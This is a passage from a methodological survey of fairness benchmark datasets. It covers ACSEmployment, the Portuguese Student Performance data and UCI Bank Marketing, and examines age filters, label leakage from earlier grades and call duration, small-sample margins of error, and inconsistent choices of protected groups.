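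The constant predictor's accuracy of 56.7% suggests instead that the accuracies come from a table with the age filter. *Algebraic Evaluation Theorems* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2024), which used the task to test a way of grading classifiers without an answer key, counted 1,472,722 people at work and 1,763,385 others, so a constant "no" is right for only 54.5% of the full table. The cap of 100,000 rows per state changes the mix of states, but it could produce the difference only by removing far more workers than their share of the table. The age filter explains the difference better. If it left about 2.6 million people, the 1.47 million at work would be 56.7% of them, and the constant predictor would always answer "yes".

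Children make the task easier, because a model needs only the age column to get all of them right. A model that is right for 78.5% of the 2.6 million people inside the age limits and for everyone outside them has an accuracy of about 83% on the full table. The best model that Cruz and Hardt trained on ACSEmployment reached 83.1%. They also tuned their models much more thoroughly, so the match may be partly luck, but two papers using different tables can clearly report accuracies several points apart for equally good models. The choice of table also changes which answer is most common.

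Studies still describe the data both with and without an age limit. *A Differentiable Rank-Based Objective For Better Feature Learning* repeats the age limits of 16 and 90. In *A Simple and Practical Method for Reducing the Disparate Impact* (2023), a paper on private synthetic data, 46.4% of the New York rows have the label "yes", which is consistent with a table that includes children. A user who wants only adults needs to add the age condition to the task definition and should report how many rows remain.

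Cruz and Hardt give a different size, 2.3 million rows, without explaining it. They keep only the four largest racial groups, but that removes just a few percent of the rows. The age filter would leave about 2.6 million, which is still too many. They may have swapped the digits of 3.2, since their sizes for the other four folktables tasks are exactly the published counts rounded down.

### Sex, marital status and age

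For sex, the task allows the same comparisons as ACSIncome, with about twice as many rows. The gap in base rates between men and women varies across the population. In *A Biased Employment Status Algorithm*, a small audit of the 2018 Missouri data, Chung (2023) found that men were more often at work than women among White and Asian people, but less often among Black and multiracial people. A single figure for each sex averages over these opposite gaps.

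Age complicates comparisons by marital status more in ACSEmployment than in ACSIncome, because ACSEmployment includes retired people, many of them widowed. Suppose, for example, that 75% of people under 65 and 15% of older people are at work, whatever their marital status. If 20% of married people and 75% of widowed people are 65 or over, then 63% of the married and 30% of the widowed are at work, a 33-point gap in base rates that comes entirely from age.

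The missing age filter makes this worse, since code 5 of MAR covers both people who never married and everyone under 15. If 600 of 1,000 never-married adults are at work, their base rate is 60%. Adding 650 children to the group lowers the rate to 36%. A fairness method that equalizes selection rates across marital status would have to predict that either fewer married people or more children are at work.

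Comparing people of similar age helps here too. Limiting the data to an age range such as 30 to 49 removes children, most students and nearly all retired people. It leaves enough married, divorced and never-married people to compare, but few widowed people.

Age can be a sensitive attribute, but it must first be divided into groups, and a single split in the middle hides how employment varies with age. When the table includes children, a split near 40 puts schoolchildren with young workers and retired people with older workers, so the two halves can have similar base rates even though almost nobody at either extreme works. Three or more bands, such as 17 to 24, 25 to 64 and 65 to 89, separate the groups that are easy to predict from those that are hard.

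### Disability

ACSEmployment can be used to test fairness by disability status, which ACSIncome does not include. The DIS column is 1 for people with a disability and 2 for people without one. In the survey, a person counts as having a disability if they report serious difficulty with at least one of six things: hearing, seeing, thinking or remembering, walking, washing and dressing, or running errands alone. The task includes separate columns for the first three.

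Deleting DIS therefore hides disability status for only some people. Anyone with a "yes" for hearing, vision or cognitive difficulty must have a DIS value of 1, so a model can still recover it exactly. A person whose only difficulty is walking has "no" in all three columns, so the model can only guess from other features, such as age. A researcher who wants to remove disability from the features has to delete all four columns.

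Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 250 of 1,000 disabled people and 650 of 1,000 other people are at work. For demographic parity, the model must predict that the same number $n$ in each group are at work. If $n$ is between 250 and 650, at least $n - 250$ of the disabled people it flags are not at work, and it misses at least $650 - n$ workers in the other group. That makes at least 400 errors among 2,000 people, and any other $n$ gives more, so accuracy cannot exceed 80%. Many of those errors would be predictions that disabled people have work when they do not, which helps nobody.

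Equal opportunity is a more useful test here because it compares predictions only for people who are at work. A model that predicts "not working" for nearly all disabled people would be right for about 75% of the disabled group in the example, but would miss nearly all 250 workers in it. Disability becomes more common with age, so the comparison should again be among people of similar age.

The ACSEmployment rows can't replace official statistics on disability and work because, as *Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (2022) notes, folktables ignores the survey weights. For figures that describe the population, the Census Bureau's *About Employment* lists 49 tables on disability and the labour force for more than 4,000 areas.

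### How studies choose the groups

Most studies of ACSEmployment use one sensitive attribute. Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, a benchmark for comparing fairness methods, use five.

| Study | Groups |
|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | White and Black |
| Cruz and Hardt | White, Black, Asian and "some other race"; in a second run, White and Black only |
| *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* | Men and women |
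| Chung | White, Black, Asian, and two or more races |
| Defrance and colleagues | Sex, age, marital status, race and disability |

Defrance and colleagues split age at the average, merge the smaller racial groups and drop the relationship column, RELP. RELP is a proxy for marital status, but it also identifies people who live in institutions, almost none of whom are at work. Dropping it therefore removes useful information, and accuracies with and without the column are not directly comparable. Their table has all 3,236,107 rows, including those for children.

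Fairness studies on this task measure gaps for each attribute separately and for combinations of attributes. Two sexes, two age halves, five marital codes, two disability codes and four racial groups make 160 combinations, and some contain very few people even in a dataset of three million, such as young, disabled, widowed men of a minority race.

### Is being at work a favourable outcome?

The ACSEmployment label records whether a person was at work in the week before the survey, so it is not something anyone grants or refuses, as a lender does with a loan. A model that predicts "no" for a worker does not take away their job, and a "no" does not harm someone who is happily retired. As with ACSIncome, whether a "yes" is good or bad depends on how the prediction is used.

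Chung suggests two uses with opposite answers. If an agency used the prediction to decide who needs unemployment aid, a false "yes" would deny help to a person without work. If a company used it as a sign of whom to hire, a false "no" would cost a capable person a job. The decision tree in the Missouri audit made these errors at the following rates:

| | People not at work whom the model flagged | People at work whom the model missed | Share of flagged people at work |
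|---|---|---|---|
| White | 17.8% | 13.6% | 80.6% |
| Black | 17.0% | 14.0% | 75.2% |
| Asian | 21.2% | 9.5% | 79.8% |
| Two or more races | 15.1% | 22.6% | 71.3% |

Asian people have the worst error rate for the aid agency, and multiracial people have the worst for the company. The test set has only about 190 Asian and 270 multiracial people, so the first difference could easily be chance and the second is barely outside its margin of error. In the training rows, 30% of multiracial people are employed, against 45% of White people. Much of this gap probably arises because Chung's data include children and multiracial people tend to be young.

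The figures for Black and White people are more reliable, and they are a real example of the conflict Chouldechova described. The error rates nearly match, but a "yes" prediction is correct less often for Black people because their base rate in the test set is lower (37.6% against 46.2%). An employer relying on the "yes" predictions would see a difference between the groups that an agency checking error rates would not.

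Equalized odds is the easiest criterion to defend on this task because it does not require choosing a favourable label. Equal opportunity needs a stated use, such as hiring, in which missing a worker is the harmful error. Ding and colleagues intended the datasets for comparing methods and advise against relying on them alone to study inequality. A smaller gap on ACSEmployment is evidence that a method can equalize a rate on this data, whether or not doing so would benefit anyone.

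## Student Performance: predicting final grades in two Portuguese schools

The Student Performance task is to predict whether a secondary school pupil will pass mathematics or Portuguese at the end of the year, using information such as earlier grades, parents' jobs, study time and absences. The dataset is much smaller than the census tables, with 395 rows for mathematics and 649 for Portuguese, so gaps between groups often depend on a few pupils.

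### How Cortez and Silva made the dataset

In *Using Data Mining to Predict Secondary School Student Performance*, Cortez and Silva (2008) wanted to predict which pupils would fail so that schools could offer them help such as remedial classes. School failure was a serious problem in Portugal. In 2006, 40% of 18- to 24-year-olds there had left school early, compared with an EU average of 15%.

The data come from two public schools in the Alentejo region, Gabriel Pereira and Mousinho da Silveira, in the 2005–2006 school year. Both relied mostly on paper records, and the school reports contained only absences and the grades for the year's three periods. Cortez and Silva therefore wrote a questionnaire of 37 questions that fitted on one sheet of A4 and tested it on 15 pupils. In class, 788 pupils then filled it in. Cortez and Silva discarded 111 responses that lacked the details needed to match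 them to a school report, which left 677.

They also dropped some questions, because few pupils had answered the one about family income, and almost all lived with their parents and had a computer at home. Without income, the parents' education and jobs are the main signs of a pupil's social background.

The 677 pupils produced 1,044 rows in two files, one for each subject, so at least 367 pupils must be in both. The files have no pupil number, but matching rows on 13 columns such as school, age and parents' jobs gives 382 pupils in both. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Student Performance* (2014), the page that distributes the files, lists 649 instances, the number in the Portuguese file alone. If a researcher stacks the two files, the same pupil will often be in the training set for one subject and in the test set for the other. The model has then already seen that pupil's questionnaire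 and a result that is probably similar.

### The columns and the groups

The label comes from the final grade, G3, which runs from 0 to 20, and a pupil needs at least 10 to pass. In the data, 130 pupils failed mathematics and 100 failed Portuguese. Cortez and Silva also predicted the grade itself and a five-level version of it, but fairness studies of classification mostly use pass or fail.

| Subject | Columns |
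|---|---|
| Grades | G1 and G2 (first and second period), G3 (final) |
| Pupil | Sex, age, urban or rural address, health |
| Family | Family size, whether the parents live together, each parent's education and job, guardian, quality of family relationships |
| School | School, reason for choosing it, travel time, study time, past class failures, absences, extra support from school, extra support from family, paid classes, activities, nursery school, plans for higher education |
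| Free time | Internet at home, romantic relationship, free time, going out, alcohol on workdays, alcohol at weekends |

According to the repository, the column for past failures holds the number of failures if that is 1 or 2, and 4 otherwise, which would give a pupil with no failures a 4. Le Quy and colleagues, however, list its values as 0 to 3.

**Sex** is coded F or M and is the usual sensitive attribute. **Age** runs from 15 to 22, and researchers who use it generally compare pupils under 18 with those 18 or older. The older group has 111 pupils in the mathematics file and 181 in the Portuguese one.

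**Parents' cohabitation** (Pstatus) is T if the parents live together and A if they live apart. It is the closest attribute to marital status in the dataset, but it describes the student's parents and does not record why they live apart.

Le Quy and colleagues mention 2019 work by Michael Kearns and colleagues that treated romantic relationships and alcohol consumption as sensitive attributes. Pupils rated their drinking from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high) in a classroom, on a form that had to identify them. Some may well have understated it, so groups based on these columns are less reliable than groups based on sex or age.

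The files have no column for race or ethnicity, so a paper that lists race as a sensitive attribute of this dataset is wrong.

### Earlier grades give most of the answer away

Cortez and Silva suspected that G1 and G2 would dominate the predictions, so they tested every model on three sets of inputs. Setup A includes all the columns except G3. Setup B also leaves out G2, the second-period grade, and setup C leaves out both G1 and G2. They compared four kinds of model with a naive rule that uses no learning. In setup A the rule predicts a pass if G2 is a pass, in setup B it does the same with G1, and in setup C it predicts the most common label, a pass, for everyone.

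| Setup | Mathematics: naive rule | Mathematics: best model | Portuguese: naive rule | Portuguese: best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: G1 and G2 available | 91.9% | 91.2% | 89.7% | 93.0% |
| B: only G1 available | 83.8% | 83.1% | 87.5% | 90.1% |
| C: no earlier grades | 67.1% | 70.6% | 84.6% | 85.0% |

In mathematics, copying the latest earlier grade (G2) predicted the final grade (G3) better than every model that could also see the other columns. In Portuguese, the models beat copying by only about three points. This is a form of leakage, because the feature G2 contains most of the label G3. The two are grades for the same pupil in the same subject a few months apart, and Le Quy and colleagues found a correlation of more than 0.9 between them.

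The repository warns users about this and adds that predicting the final grade without G1 and G2 is harder but "much more useful". Once G2 is available, a school has little of the year left to help students. Papers do not always report whether they used the earlier grades, but the accuracy usually makes it clear. Le Quy and colleagues' logistic regression reached 94.1% accuracy in mathematics and 92.8% in Portuguese, which is not achievable without G1 and G2.

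Setup C has the opposite problem. The best mathematics model correctly classifies 14 more pupils than the constant predictor, out of 395, and the best Portuguese model three more, out of 649. Cortez and Silva mark the Portuguese difference as statistically significant and give a 95% interval of ±0.2 percentage points for the model's accuracy. But they calculated the interval from 20 repetitions of cross-validation on the same 649 pupils, so it measures how much the result changes when those pupils are reshuffled. For a new group of 649 pupils from similar schools, the margin would be nearly 3 percentage points.

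A fairness method can therefore give up very little accuracy. In a typical comparison, a method counts as a success if it closes a gap and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. In Portuguese without earlier grades, that loss would put the model below a rule that passes everybody, which has no gap on any of the usual measures. In Setup A the model beats that rule by much more, about 25 points in mathematics and 8 in Portuguese, but nearly all of that margin comes from G2. To equalize pass predictions there, a method has to predict failure for pupils whose own grades point to a pass, or the reverse.

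The other columns matter mostly for borderline pupils. One of Cortez and Silva's decision trees for Portuguese, fitted to the whole file, uses the mother's job to classify pupils with a G1 below 10 and a G2 of exactly 9. It predicts a pass if she is a teacher or her job is listed as "other", and a fail if she works in health care or the civil service or is at home. A comparison by sex would not show that two pupils with the same grades get different predictions because of their mothers' jobs.

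In setup C, which leaves out the grades, the most important column in both subjects is the number of past failures. It contributes 21.8% of total importance in the best mathematics model and 16.8% in the best Portuguese model. So even this setup relies on the pupil's earlier results, in a coarser form.

### Pass rates of girls and boys

Le Quy and colleagues give the shares of each file made up by girls who passed, girls who failed, boys who passed and boys who failed. In the mathematics file these are 33.7%, 19.0%, 33.4% and 13.9%. Girls make up 52.7% of that file, so their pass rate is 33.7/52.7, or 63.9%. The same calculation gives the other rates, and multiplying each share by the size of the file gives the counts.

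| | Girls who passed | Boys who passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 133 of 208 (63.9%) | 132 of 187 (70.6%) | 6.7 points, boys ahead |
| Portuguese | 333 of 383 (86.9%) | 216 of 266 (81.2%) | 5.7 points, girls ahead |

The text of the same survey contradicts these figures twice. It gives the ratio of male to female pupils as 208 to 187 in mathematics and 383 to 266 in Portuguese, which swaps the sexes, directly after stating that girls are the majority. It also describes boys as tending to score high in Portuguese, although its own pass rates are higher for girls. The survey's overview of datasets also lists 649 rows for mathematics instead of 395.

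The direction of the gap depends on the subject, so a paper that treats girls as the disadvantaged group should specify which file it used. Both gaps are within the 95% margin of error, which is about 9 points in mathematics and just under 6 in Portuguese, so chance could produce them even if girls and boys in such schools were equally likely to pass.

### Who loses from a wrong prediction

Most studies treat a pass as the positive label, which suits predictions used to award something desirable, such as a place on a course. Cortez and Silva had remedial classes in mind. For that use, pupils wrongly predicted to pass lose out because nobody offers them help.

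Equal opportunity compares only the pupils who pass, so it cannot detect failing pupils who are wrongly predicted to pass. A researcher who takes the original purpose seriously has to compare false positive rates, which are calculated from the pupils who failed. The Portuguese file has only 50 such pupils of each sex.

### One pupil can reverse the result

A test set with 30% of the Portuguese file has 195 pupils, of whom about 30 failed, or about 15 of each sex. One more correct prediction among the failing pupils of either sex therefore raises that group's accuracy by about 7 percentage points.

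Le Quy and colleagues used one such split. Their published rates allow only whole numbers of pupils, so it is possible to work back to the counts:

| Portuguese test set | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, and the model predicted a pass | 105 of 109 (96.3%) | 57 of 60 (95.0%) |
| Failed, and the model predicted a fail | 9 of 12 (75.0%) | 10 of 14 (71.4%) |

The counts reproduce the reported accuracy of 92.8%. The model correctly identified failing girls at a rate 3.6 percentage points higher than failing boys. If it had identified one more failing boy, the boys' rate would have been 3.6 points higher instead. The 95% margin of error is about 34 points either way, so the result is compatible with a large gap in either direction.

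The gap in pass rates between girls and boys is also more than twice as large in the mathematics test set as in the whole file. Of its 119 pupils, 31 of 58 girls and 42 of 61 boys passed, a gap of 15 points. The survey reports a demographic parity difference of 20 points for mathematics, most of which comes from which pupils happened to be in the test set. Its equalized odds figure of 16 points, the sum of the gaps in true and false positive rates, depends largely on the failing pupils, among whom the model misclassified one of 27 girls and three of 19 boys.

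Repeating the experiment on many splits keeps the result from depending on one random split, but it doesn't add failing pupils. Even if every pupil in the Portuguese file appeared in a test set once, a gap between the 50 failing girls and the 50 failing boys would have a margin of error of about 17 points. Reducing this to 5 points would take roughly 600 failing pupils of each sex.

### Almost no gap by sex, and a doubtful gap by age

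The dataset is appealing partly because there are few European alternatives. In *Exploration of Potential New Benchmark for Fairness Evaluation in Europe*, Legast, Koutsoviti-Koumeri and colleagues (2024) looked for a replacement for UCI Adult, COMPAS and a German credit table, the three most popular fairness datasets. They wanted an open table about Europeans, no more than 25 years old, with a label that represents a good or bad outcome for the person. A search engine covering more than 200 fairness datasets gave them 22 candidates, three of them European. Only Student Performance met all the conditions.

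They then tested one fairness method on Adult, COMPAS and the Portuguese file. The method, by Elisa Celis and colleagues, trains a classifier under the constraint that the lower group's selection rate must be at least a fraction τ of the higher group's. A τ of 0 means no constraint, 0.8 corresponds to the four-fifths rule, and 1 requires equal rates. They increased τ from 0 to 1 and averaged the results over ten folds:

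- **Adult, by sex.** All three group measures (demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds) improved, and accuracy fell clearly as soon as the constraint came in.
- **COMPAS, by sex.** The same measures got worse for τ between 0.1 and 0.7. They improved at higher values, where accuracy dropped.
- **Student Performance, by sex.** The model without any constraint was already almost fair on demographic parity and equal opportunity, and no constrained model did better.
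- **Student Performance, by age.** There was a clear gap in selection rates between pupils under 18 and older ones, and even the weakest constraint removed most of it.

A researcher who had tested the method on only one of these datasets would have concluded that it works, that it does harm, or that it is unnecessary, depending on the dataset. Legast and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets and justifying the choice.

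Measured bias by sex was larger under equalized odds than under the other two measures. Sampling error is a likely reason, because a tenth of the Portuguese file has about five failing pupils of each sex, so one misclassified pupil changes a group's false positive rate by about 20 percentage points.

The result for age looks more useful, because there is a gap to close. But Legast and colleagues doubt that age should count as a sensitive attribute here. Pupils who are older than the rest have usually failed before, which is normally a legitimate reason to expect a lower grade. A method that equalizes selection rates by age may therefore make the model ignore school results. The files also do not record which school year a pupil is in, so an 18-year-old could be repeating a year or be in the last year on schedule. Comparing older and younger pupils who have no past failures would partly separate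 the effect of age from that of past failure, although few older pupils might remain.

### Testing on labels with a known bias

Accuracy on a fairness benchmark means agreement with the recorded labels. If those labels come from prejudiced decisions, a model that corrects the prejudice scores as less accurate than one that repeats it. Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, used the Portuguese pupils to avoid this problem. They treated the real results as fair labels and collected a second, biased set from people who guessed how the pupils had done. Lenders's doctoral thesis, *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (2024), describes the experiment in detail.

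Each participant saw eight pupils, each described by eight facts and a common male or female first name, then ranked them and guessed their grades. Some participants had first read material suggesting that boys do worse at school. One version showed two boys with low grades and a girl with a high one, and another showed statistics on how risk factors affect boys more. A pilot study had already found that people sometimes gave the same profile a lower grade when it had a boy's name.

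For testing, Lenders used a version of the biased labels based on the rankings. It marks the two lowest-ranked pupils in each set of eight as failing and the two highest as passing, and the other four apparently keep their real results.

| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Really passed | 361 of 428 (84.3%) | 346 of 428 (80.8%) |
| Marked as passing in the biased labels | 324 of 428 (75.7%) | 248 of 428 (57.9%) |
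| Passed, but marked as failing | 54 of 361 (15.0%) | 105 of 346 (30.3%) |
| Failed, but marked as passing | 17 of 67 (25.4%) | 7 of 82 (8.5%) |

A gap of 3.5 points in the real results became almost 18 points in the biased labels. Part of this bias against boys came through study time and drinking, which act as proxies for sex. Of the 272 pupils who studied less than two hours a week, 94 passed but had a biased label of "fail", and about two-thirds of that group were boys. Among pupils with very high alcohol consumption, girls had this error slightly more often than boys (37% against 34%), but many more of these pupils were boys. Simulated data in which a researcher flips labels at random within one group would not have this pattern.

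Lenders trained models on the biased labels and tested them on both sets. She compared four interventions:

- **Massaging** changes some training labels so that the two groups' pass rates match.
- **Situation testing** compares each person with similar people from the other group and corrects labels that look discriminatory.
- **The reductions method** is the in-processing approach of Agarwal and colleagues.
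- **Meta fair learning** is the method that Legast and colleagues used.

Massaging and the reductions method looked effective on the biased labels because they narrowed the gap between boys and girls with little loss of accuracy. On the real results they still narrowed the gap, but they were worse at predicting who had passed. Lenders calls this "window dressing". A method can equalize the pass rates by passing more boys without picking the boys who deserve to pass. Situation testing did well on the real results when she combined it with logistic regression, though its performance depended on the type of model. Meta fair learning had acceptable accuracy but left a fairly large gap.

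The comparison assumes that the real results are fair. Lenders argues that every pupil had the chance to sit the exam, that teachers usually mark with fixed criteria, and that boys and girls passed at similar rates. She accepts that pupils did not have equal chances to prepare, for example because some could pay for private lessons. Cortez and Silva describe the label, G3, as the last of three evaluations by the pupil's own school, which makes it less like an anonymous exam than Lenders's description suggests. The data cannot show whether the teachers who gave these grades had stereotypes of their own. The participants were volunteers from social media and survey exchange sites rather than teachers or admissions officers.

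The new dataset is also still small, at 856 rows. Only 677 pupils had usable questionnaires, so some pupils must appear twice, once for each subject. Unless a researcher keeps both of a pupil's rows on the same side of the train-test split, the same pupil may appear in both the training and test data.

Few other datasets have both kinds of label. Defrance and colleagues included this one in ABCFair, although they ran most of their experiments on ordinary data. Legast, Calders and Fouss (2026), in *No evaluation without fair representation*, instead start from real tables with little discrimination and add a bias of known size to the training data. For a label that comes from a score $S$, such as a grade, they compute

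$$S_b = S - \beta_l \cdot A \cdot \text{scale} + N$$

where $A$ is 1 for the disadvantaged group and 0 for the other, $\beta_l$ sets the strength of the bias, scale is half the range of the scores, and $N$ is random noise. If grades run from 0 to 20, the scale is 10. A $\beta_l$ of 0.2 then takes 2 points off every pupil in the disadvantaged group, so a pupil with an 11 drops to a 9 and becomes a fail, before any noise.

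They found no trade-off between fairness and accuracy when they tested models on data without the added bias. Most studies use biased test sets, so part of the accuracy that a fairness method seems to lose may only be agreement with unfair labels. The result assumes that the original table was fair. For grades, as for most labels, researchers have to justify that assumption with information from outside the data.

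## Bank Marketing: predicting who accepts a term deposit

The Bank Marketing task is to predict whether a client of a Portuguese bank will agree to a term deposit, a savings product that pays interest on money left untouched for a fixed period. Each row describes a client the bank phoned to offer a deposit, and the label is the client's answer. About 12% said yes. The data have no column for sex or race, so fairness researchers group clients by marital status or age.

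### How the bank's calls became a dataset

Moro, Cortez and Rita (2014), in *A Data-Driven Approach to Predict the Success of Bank Telemarketing*, wanted to help the bank choose whom to call. They analysed 52,944 contacts from May 2008 to June 2013, of which 6,557 ended in a sale. Agents offered the deposit either when they rang clients from a list or when clients rang about something else. The 2008 financial crisis had put Portuguese banks under pressure to raise deposits, and the bank called every client in its database without filtering.

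The researchers started with 150 features and kept 22. The 150 included the client's sex, the agent's sex and whether the two matched, but of these they kept only the agent's sex. In the final neural network, the most important feature was the three-month Euribor, a benchmark interest rate for lending between European banks, followed by the direction of the call. The bank's own descriptions of the client mattered little, and six client attributes ranked last.

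The results also depended heavily on whether the network was tested on later calls. Moro and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random buyer a higher score than a random non-buyer. The network reached 0.929 on a random sample of the calls up to June 2012, but only 0.794 on the following year's calls, even with retraining after every ten calls. Part of the drop came from choosing the features on the earlier sample. Most fairness papers split the rows at random, so they measure accuracy under conditions closer to the first, easier test.

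### Four files with two sets of columns

The UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Bank Marketing* (2012) has four files: two complete datasets and a random 10% sample of each.

| File | Rows | Inputs | Columns that only this pair has |
|---|---|---|---|
| bank-full | 45,211 | 16 | Average yearly balance, day of the month |
| bank | 4,521 | 16 | The same |
| bank-additional-full | 41,188 | 20 | Day of the week, Euribor, consumer prices, consumer confidence, number of employees, change in employment |
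| bank-additional | 4,119 | 20 | The same |

All four files include age, job, marital status, education, loans, credit in default, the month and length of the last call, and the history of earlier contacts. Some codes also differ between the older and newer pairs. For a client the bank had never contacted before, one column contains -1 in the older pair and 999 in the newer pair. Education has four values in the older pair and eight in the newer one.

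The repository's table of variables mixes the two versions. It lists the balance, which only the older pair of files has, alongside the education codes of the newer pair. It also describes one column as the day of the week, although in the older files that column holds the day of the month.

The dates are also a common source of error. The older pair covers May 2008 to November 2010, according to its documentation, *Bank Marketing* (Cortez and Moro, 2012), and the newer pair covers the same months. The often-quoted range of 2008 to 2013 describes the data in the 2014 paper, which were not released in full. Le Quy and colleagues wrongly give that range for the public data, as does *fairret* (2023), a paper on a software framework for training fairer models.

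None of the files has a client number. The columns on earlier campaigns show that the bank contacted some people repeatedly, so one person may have several rows. Nobody outside the bank can check whether a random split puts the same person in both the training and test sets.

### Call duration gives the answer away

The "duration" column holds the length of the last call in seconds. Uninterested clients hang up quickly, while those who agree stay on the line to arrange the deposit. Le Quy and colleagues found that 1.5% of calls shorter than two minutes ended in a "yes", compared with 48.4% of those longer than ten minutes.

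A bank deciding whom to call cannot know how long the call will last, and once the call ends, it also knows whether the customer accepted. In *Bank Marketing (with social/economic context)* (2014), the documentation for the newer files, Moro and colleagues warn that call duration should serve only "for benchmark purposes" and that a realistic model has to leave it out. They left it out of their own 2014 models but kept the length of earlier calls in the same campaign, which the bank knows in advance.

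Fairness papers and software do not follow the warning consistently. AIF360 has two loaders for the dataset. The loader in its scikit-learn module uses the 45,211 rows of the older file and drops duration unless the user asks to keep it. The original loader reads the newer columns and drops nothing by default. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (O'Neill and Costello, 2026) keeps duration, grouped into three bands. OpenML (2022), a site for sharing datasets, distributes a copy with only seven inputs for comparing models on numerical features. Judging by the column order, these inputs include duration but not marital status.

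Including call duration affects fairness results as well as accuracy. With duration in the table, a model's predictions and the gap between groups in them mostly reflect how the call went. Without it, the model relies on what the bank knew beforehand, which is the information the bank would use to decide whom to call. The two gaps measure different things, so a paper should state which version it used.

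Removing rows with missing values can change the data even more. The newer files mark missing values as "unknown", and deleting every row that contains one leaves 30,488 of the 41,188. In AIF360's version of the older file, the same step leaves only 7,842 of 45,211. This is probably because the result of the previous campaign is unknown for everyone the bank had not contacted before, so the remaining rows are mostly clients it had already contacted.

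### Marital status

The marital status column has the values "married", "single" and "divorced", and "divorced" includes widowed people. The newer files add "unknown" for 80 rows. According to *Fast and effective algorithms for fair clustering at scale* (2026), the older file has 27,214 married, 12,790 single and 5,207 divorced or widowed clients.

Most classification studies merge the last two groups, which gives 60.2% married and 39.8% not. The merged group contains students, people who divorced at 40 and widows of 80. It also contains unmarried people who live with a partner, since the file has no column on the household. Keeping three groups avoids some of this mixing, but only age can separate the divorced from the widowed, and only roughly.

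### Age, and how a cut-off travelled

Clients in the older file are aged 18 to 95, and studies group them by age in different ways. The earliest of these studies, *Fairness Constraints* (2015), trained classifiers under a limit on unfairness and compared clients aged 25 to 60 with everyone younger or older. It called the first group "protected", although it contains about 95% of the clients. *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018) used five age groups of about equal size, and *Fair Tree Classifier using Strong Demographic Parity* (2021) separated clients aged 65 and over from the rest.

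The most influential choice is probably the default in AIF360, because many papers load the data through it. The library's older documentation describes clients aged 25 or over as privileged and younger ones as unprivileged, "as in GermanDataset". This refers to German Credit, a table of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. Le Quy and colleagues found that 42.1% of people up to 25 in that table had bad ratings, compared with 27.2% of older people, which is a reason to consider the young disadvantaged. The library applied the same cut-off to Bank Marketing, but that reason does not hold there because the dataset is about savings.

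The current documentation treats clients aged 25 to 59 as privileged and cites the survey by Le Quy and colleagues as its source. The survey, which took its split from earlier work including *Fairness Constraints*, also puts 60-year-olds in the middle group. The 2015 paper called this middle group protected, not privileged.

Some papers still use the old cut-off of 25. *FairRF* (d'Alosio, Hort and colleagues, 2026), which searches for models with a good balance of accuracy and fairness, divides 30,488 clients at that age. So does *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026). A 70-year-old client may therefore be in opposite groups in two results for "Bank, by age".

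### The "disadvantaged" group says yes more often

Le Quy and colleagues break down the older file by marital status and answer. Unmarried clients who accepted make up 5.6% of all rows, unmarried clients who refused 34.2%, married clients who accepted 6.1% and married clients who refused 54.1%. The acceptance rate is therefore 5.6/39.8, or 14.1%, for unmarried clients and 6.1/60.2, or 10.1%, for married clients. With this many rows, the margin of error on the 4-point gap is only about 0.6 points.

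The survey treats unmarried people as the protected group, a term that usually means the group at risk of unfavourable treatment. But unmarried people have the higher rate of the label the survey counts as positive.

The same happens with age, and the gap is larger. *An Empirical Study of Accuracy, Fairness, Explainability, Distributional Robustness, and Adversarial Robustness* (2021) divides clients at age 25 and splits the 30,488 complete rows by month to test how a change in the data affects models. Among clients last called between January and August, 18.75% of those under 25 accepted, against 11.1% of the others. Among those last called between September and December, the figures were 57.3% and 19.0%. Over both periods, about 23% of clients under 25 accepted, against 12% of the others.

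| Grouping | Group usually treated as disadvantaged | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| Marital status, 45,211 rows | Not married: 14.1% | Married: 10.1% |
| Age cut at 25, 30,488 rows | Under 25: about 23% | 25 and over: about 12% |
| Age cut at 25 and 60, 41,188 rows | Under 25 or over 60: 33.9% | 25 to 60: 10.1% |

The last row comes from *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021), with a correction. Its table gives 1,978 people aged 25 to 60 and 39,210 outside that range. These labels must be swapped, because Le Quy and colleagues count 43,214 clients between 25 and 60 in the older file and only 1,997 others. Because of this error, the paper concludes that the protected group accepts less often, when it actually accepts more than three times as often.

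The figures also suggest that clients over 60 are the most likely to accept. If those under 25 accept about 23% of the time and the combined rate is 34%, the over-60s must accept roughly 40% of the time. The old AIF360 cut-off puts the over-60s in the privileged group, where they are too few to change that group's acceptance rate much.

Some papers report the size of the gap but not its direction. d'Alosio and colleagues, for example, follow earlier studies in taking the absolute value of the demographic parity difference. A gap of 10 points is then the same result whether the model favours the young or the old, and "reducing bias against the unprivileged group" can mean giving that group fewer positive predictions.

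The dataset also has few young clients. About 870 of the 30,488 rows are clients under 25, and about 200 of them accepted. A test set with 30% of the rows, as in *FairRF*, includes about 60 of those who accepted, so the true positive rate for young clients has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points. d'Alosio and colleagues repeated the split 20 times, but as with the Portuguese pupils, repeating it adds no new people to the 200.

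As in the census tasks, age may explain part of the gap by marital status, and the dataset is large enough to compare married and unmarried clients of similar age. Deleting the age column does not remove all information about age, because the job column includes the values "student" and "retired".

### Saying "no" to everyone

In the older file, 88.3% of clients refused, so a rule that predicts "no" for everyone is right 88.3% of the time. Like any constant predictor, it also has no gap between groups in how often it predicts "yes".

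Le Quy and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 70% of the rows and tested it on the rest, about 13,560 clients. Its accuracy was 88.55%, but it found only about 16% of the buyers. If the test set had the same share of refusals as the whole file, the model classified roughly 34 more clients correctly than a rule that predicts every client refuses. A fairness method that lowered the model's accuracy by more than a quarter of a percentage point would then be less accurate than that rule.

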